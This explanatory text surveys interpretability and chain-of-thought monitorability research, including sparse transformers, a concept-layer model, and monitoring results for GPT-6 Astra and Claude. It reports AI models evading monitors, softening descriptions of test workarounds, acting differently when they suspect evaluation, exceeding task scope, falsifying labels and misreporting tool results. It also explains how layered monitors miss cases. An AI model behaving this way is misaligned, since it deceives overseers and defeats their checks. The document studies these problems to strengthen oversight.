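In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which limits how much the model can spread one concept over many neurons.

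The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each one. When the models were equally good at predicting code overall, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary ones. The circuit for closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

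Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by intervention. The model could still do the task when they fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, but it did badly when they removed only the circuit. They also used one circuit to predict a previously unknown fault. To decide how deeply a list is nested, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Longer text should dilute this average and make the model get long lists wrong, which is what happened. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Few explanations in the earlier sections have passed such a demanding test.

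When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits smaller and easier to read, but makes the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. But Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and understanding each circuit took a researcher about a day. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and use, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

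*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models as readable stand-ins for existing ordinary models, with a layer-by-layer translation between the two. This could extend the method to larger models, but a stand-in may produce the same output as the original model through different computations, so it would have to pass the same tests as a transcoder.

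In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models need not give up more to be readable. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then another 150 billion. Before it produces a token, its internal state passes through a layer of concepts. These come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which the researchers built by using software to tag millions of documents and merge the tags.

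Two parts of the design address the faithfulness problems of earlier methods. First, each concept adds a fixed direction to the state from which the model computes its next-token scores, so each score is exactly the sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder that no named concept covers. In an invented example, a score of 10 for "Paris" might consist of 6 from a concept for France, 3 from one for capital cities and 1 from the remainder. SAE features, by contrast, only approximate an activation.

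The second is how the model treats missing input. Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked words, so it has learned to represent "no information at this position". Researchers can therefore mask a word to measure its effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Photographs with grey holes, by contrast, were unfamiliar to classifiers that had not been trained on them.

The concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant across a thousandfold range of computing budgets. It accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would account for less than 1% in a model as large as the most capable ones. Larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied more on the named concepts and less on the remainder. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much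 computing power, so the gap may come partly from Steerling-8B's shorter training and partly from the concept layer.

These results come from models far smaller than the most capable ones, so the claim about larger models is an extrapolation. The two projects also explain different amounts of the computation, which is probably why their conclusions about scale differ. Gao and colleagues trace a task from the input to the output. Steerling-8B's exact sum covers only the last step, and the layers that determine which concepts are active are as opaque as those of any other language model. If a concept for flattery raised the score of a word in a reply, an overseer could see this and turn the concept down. The overseer could also find out which words in the prompt affected the output, but not how the model got from those words to flattery.

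## Evidence from frontier models in use

Sparse networks and concept layers are still small-scale experiments. Developers oversee frontier models by reading chains of thought and training probes, and Anthropic also uses an activation verbaliser. Their reports cover far more ordinary behaviour than experiments with planted hints. But nobody knows the correct explanations in advance, and two models in a comparison usually differ in size, data and design at once.

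A finding from this work can still be reliable if someone confirms it by other means, for instance by finding the faulty training data that an explanation pointed to. A change in a score between models is also useful to know about, even when its cause is unclear. But the reports can't show how often problems went undetected.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable, mainly in comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

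In each test, the model does a task and a monitor, itself a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what the model did. Some tests add a hint or make another change, and the monitor must decide whether the addition or change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. The rest ask about a property of the result, such as whether a program games its grading. In the tests described here, OpenAI did nothing to change what the model revealed to the monitor.

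The score is one for which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released the code:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. A filter also limits the influence of questions where a hint's apparent effect may be due to chance, which was a weakness of the earlier hint experiments.

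| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, though the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that had access only to actions. Astra's actions revealed more than Sol's, but not enough to make up for the information missing from its reasoning.

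Most of the fall came from shorter reasoning. Astra wrote less than Sol, more often wrote nothing or almost nothing, and often omitted or softened the evidence that the monitor needed. At the medium setting for reasoning effort, it scored lower than Sol on almost every task. On three tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. But shorter reasoning still makes Astra harder to oversee, because an overseer can monitor only the reasoning it writes.

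On two other tasks, the gap remained even when the reasoning was longer. One of them paired a health question with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent case for them, much as in the hint experiments. Astra's final answers did cite the opinion more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a real improvement in faithfulness. By contrast, the models in Young's study rarely acknowledged hints in their final answers.

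Wording also mattered. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. It also warns that some of Astra's better scores for actions mean little. On one task, the difference came mostly from two of Sol's runs that had confused the monitor.

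When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, Astra evaded it better than Sol. Monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions were generally more reliable than those that read only the reasoning.

### Competing explanations for the fall

OpenAI thinks that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning and is less inclined to do so. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, support the first claim. AISI measured how long humans would need for competition mathematics problems that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. This was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure could be too high if its training data included some of the problems.

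The argument that hard tasks need written reasoning still applies to tasks beyond that limit, but there are now fewer of them. AISI also found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and more likely to contain phrases with no clear meaning, though it was usually possible to follow. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice or make any claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

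*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, adds two other causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.

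*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' concern that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Critics suspect that the network's design is the reason. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), press reports suggest that Astra is a "looped transformer", which OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed. A looped network sends the activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more successive steps of computation before it has to write anything.

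The two sides are partly discussing different measurements. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, where a looped design would be expected to help. OpenAI could settle the question by training two models, one looped and one not, on the same data with the same computing power, and running the monitorability tests on both. Outsiders can't do this for a model of Astra's size.

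### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for causes throughout a model's development. It measures what a model can do without a chain of thought, and its controllability, which is how well it follows instructions about its reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. Both abilities should make monitoring harder.

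Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, affects the first. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes have the same effect.

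draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and calls on all frontier developers to publish their figures. Newer models tend to differ in many ways besides perplexity, so a correlation across models doesn't prove that perplexity is responsible. A causal link is plausible, though. Text on the internet often gives an answer without the working, and a model that predicts such an answer well has to do the working in a single pass. If the link is causal, developers can't easily avoid it, because lower perplexity is what pretraining is for.

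Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability, which has risen quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and none followed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI called these low rates good news for monitoring. In the September tests, which used chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. In AISI's test, the rate was 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, with lower rates for longer reasoning.

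Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, so an accident like the one with Gemini 4 Argon probably didn't cause the rise.

OpenAI acknowledges that neither measure is the same as monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out the steps, and a model that can write in lowercase on request may never disguise its reasoning unprompted. Some of the rise in controllability could reflect better instruction-following. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

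Other evidence supports this. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, according to Davies and Bearman. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

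### When the monitor and the model both change

Developers also use monitors to judge whether a new model behaves better than the last one. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It gave each unfinished task to two models, Astra and Sol, and used another language model to simulate the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned.

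OpenAI's misalignment monitors read the reasoning as well as the actions, however, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Some of the drop could therefore come from the monitors missing more cases, but probably not all of it. If the monitor had caught every serious case for Sol, it would have had to miss more than half of Astra's for the two models to be equally bad. Deleted files and disabled safeguards also show up in the actions, whatever the reasoning contains, though subtler faults, such as deliberately poor research, might not.

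Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this check doesn't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

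Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was more cautious. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because across its tests Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at a higher one.

AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks show another limit. In runs chosen because misbehaviour was more likely, Astra always considered the scope of its assignment in its reasoning, but often exceeded it anyway. In its reasoning, it also often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. AISI can't yet tell how far this belief influenced Astra's actions. Reading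 more of the same reasoning wouldn't settle this causal question, and AISI is running further experiments.

### Audits of Claude with natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's auditors used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview to try to detect suspicions that the models didn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their case studies with other methods, but some of that evidence is much stronger than the rest.

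In the most convincing case, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had formed a belief about the user's native language. The auditors traced the behaviour to faulty training data, in which English prompts were paired with replies in other languages.

This is good confirmation because the data exist outside the model, and anyone with access can read them without trusting a verbaliser. It is stronger evidence that the description was useful than that its exact wording was right. "Claude believes the user is a native speaker" and "Claude has learned to link this kind of message with that language" would both have led the auditors to the same files. Someone investigating the odd replies might also have found the files without an NLA.

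In another case, Claude called a tool and then misreported the result. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already settled on an answer before the tool returned a different one, and attribution graphs supported this account. Both methods are incomplete and work from the same model's activations, so they share some weaknesses. But a graph doesn't depend on a language model that writes fluent prose, so it is unlikely to repeat a verbaliser's confabulation by chance. Agreement between the two methods is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between two descriptions from the same NLA.

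In some tests, the descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was being evaluated, although it had written nothing to that effect. This may be the most important finding, but it has the weakest evidence. The experiments with more realistic prompts and steering, discussed earlier, can't rule out that the activation only encoded how artificial the prompts looked, and there was nothing like the faulty training files to check the descriptions against.

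The 9.6% figure for Astra covers only the suspicions it wrote down, and a model that writes less may leave more of them out. The true rate is probably higher, unless some of the written remarks were misleading. An NLA can suggest that unwritten suspicion exists, but its descriptions contain so many false claims that the share mentioning a test cannot serve as an accurate measurement.

### Alarms that don't explain themselves

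Monitoring doesn't have to rely on the chain of thought alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes on the model's activations. A language model then reviews what the agent did, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond.

A typical probe is extremely simple. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds the results and an offset b, and turns the total into a probability:

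p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The list of weights, w, is as unreadable as the activation, and a reader who sees that p is, say, 0.97 doesn't learn why. A probe is therefore almost entirely unreadable. It may not be faithful either, since the model may not use the information that the probe detects. This can be acceptable for an alarm, which is useful even if it can't distinguish a serious problem from a harmless one, as long as someone investigates when it goes off.

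The benefit of layers is that a cheap check can cover everything, leaving the expensive ones for suspicious cases. Suppose 100 of a million runs are harmful and each layer examines only what the previous one flagged. These figures are invented:

| | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe (catches 95%, wrongly flags 2%) | 95 | about 20,000 |
| Reviewer (catches 90% of those, wrongly flags 1%) | about 86 | about 200 |

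People would have to review fewer than 300 runs, about 30% of them harmful. But 14 harmful runs would get through. The probe would have missed five of those, so nothing able to read the model's reasoning would ever examine them. Catching those five would require checking runs that the probe had cleared, since any layers added after it would never receive them.

OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents are a biased sample because they include only those somebody noticed. Auditing ordinary traffic is better for estimating what the monitors miss, though serious cases may be so rare that a sample contains none.

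AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. By that definition, a less informative chain of thought needn't make a model less monitorable overall if other methods improve. For Astra, however, the score also fell for monitors that read both reasoning and actions. AISI adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so probes may not fill the gap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Astra and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

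### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge this only from what developers publish. Davies and Bearman propose five disclosures, chosen from 21 candidates, one for each condition that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on.

| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | Raw chains of thought and details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
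| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score on a standard scale |
| The reasoning reflects the computation | Scores on a varied set of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| The reasoning adds something to the actions | The difference between monitors with and without it |

The review covered what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. None of the three had disclosed everything on the list, but each item had been disclosed by at least one of them, so disclosing the full set is feasible. The companies are hard to compare because they use different tests, most of them private.

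Access to the reasoning comes first because nobody can check the other figures without it. When Apollo evaluated Astra, it couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

Developers have a non-commercial reason to keep raw reasoning private. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the chain of thought in its first reasoning model mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to prevent competitors from training on it. Showing the raw text to a few qualified evaluators would create much less of that pressure than showing it to every user.

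Publishing a bad result doesn't oblige a company to act on it. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI drew heavy scrutiny for Astra's lower monitorability but released the model anyway, so reputational damage may not be enough to make a company act. There is also some formal pressure in Europe, where, according to Constantin, the EU's code of practice requires developers to report on monitorability to the AI Office.

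### The dispute over reliance

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on chains of thought. Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. A network computes many things at once across many components, while a chain of thought is a single line of argument, so the text will often leave out or misstate what mattered. Their case is strongest when somebody has to justify an individual decision. A patient who asks why a model recommended surgery needs the actual reasons for that recommendation, even if the model's reasoning is informative on average. When a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, Astra defended them with arguments that looked independent of that opinion, which is the kind of failure Barez and colleagues warn about.

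Korbak and colleagues make a more limited claim in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They accept that the text is incomplete and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. But monitoring can work without a full explanation if models that are planning something harmful mention it often enough, and models have done so in practice. The best argument for their view is that few other methods can reveal an intention before the model acts on it, in words that a person can check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

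They also called the opportunity fragile and asked developers to measure monitorability and weigh it when deciding how to train and release models. Pachocki was a co-author. Astra's results fit their warning but also weaken the case for relying on the method in future.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because one is mostly about explaining a decision and the other about detecting misbehaviour. They do conflict when a monitor finds nothing wrong in a chain of thought. A reader persuaded by Korbak and colleagues might take that as modest reassurance, while one persuaded by Barez and colleagues would give it very little weight.

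In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team set aside the question of complete explanation. They argue that researchers should choose tasks that matter for safety, try the simplest method first, and judge every method by how well it performs. Years of work on SAEs support this argument. The team had found that simple probes detected harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts better than SAE-based ones did, a disappointing result for a method meant to uncover a model's real concepts. Judging methods by their performance also lets researchers find out when they are wrong.

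The main objection is that a method can do well on a test task for the wrong reasons, as Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical random highlights would. Researchers also have to think of the task in advance. They would probably not have thought to test for replies in the wrong language caused by mismatched training pairs, a problem that a method producing open-ended descriptions helped to find.

The deciding evidence would be a record of real incidents that people discovered without using any of these methods, for instance through a customer's complaint or a security log. Researchers could mix the saved data from these incidents with similar runs where nothing went wrong, then test which incidents each method would have caught. If the reasoning revealed most of them, and showed more than the actions alone, that would support Korbak and colleagues. If the reasoning usually showed no sign of a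 problem, Barez and colleagues would be right to distrust it when it looks harmless. If a probe did just as well as reading the reasoning, overseers could use the probe for detection without first settling whether the reasoning was faithful.

Such a record barely exists. Davies and Bearman describe one candidate, the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They call it arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor wasn't running during the incident. OpenAI has said the monitor would probably have caught the agents, but this is the developer's own judgment, made afterwards, about a single case.
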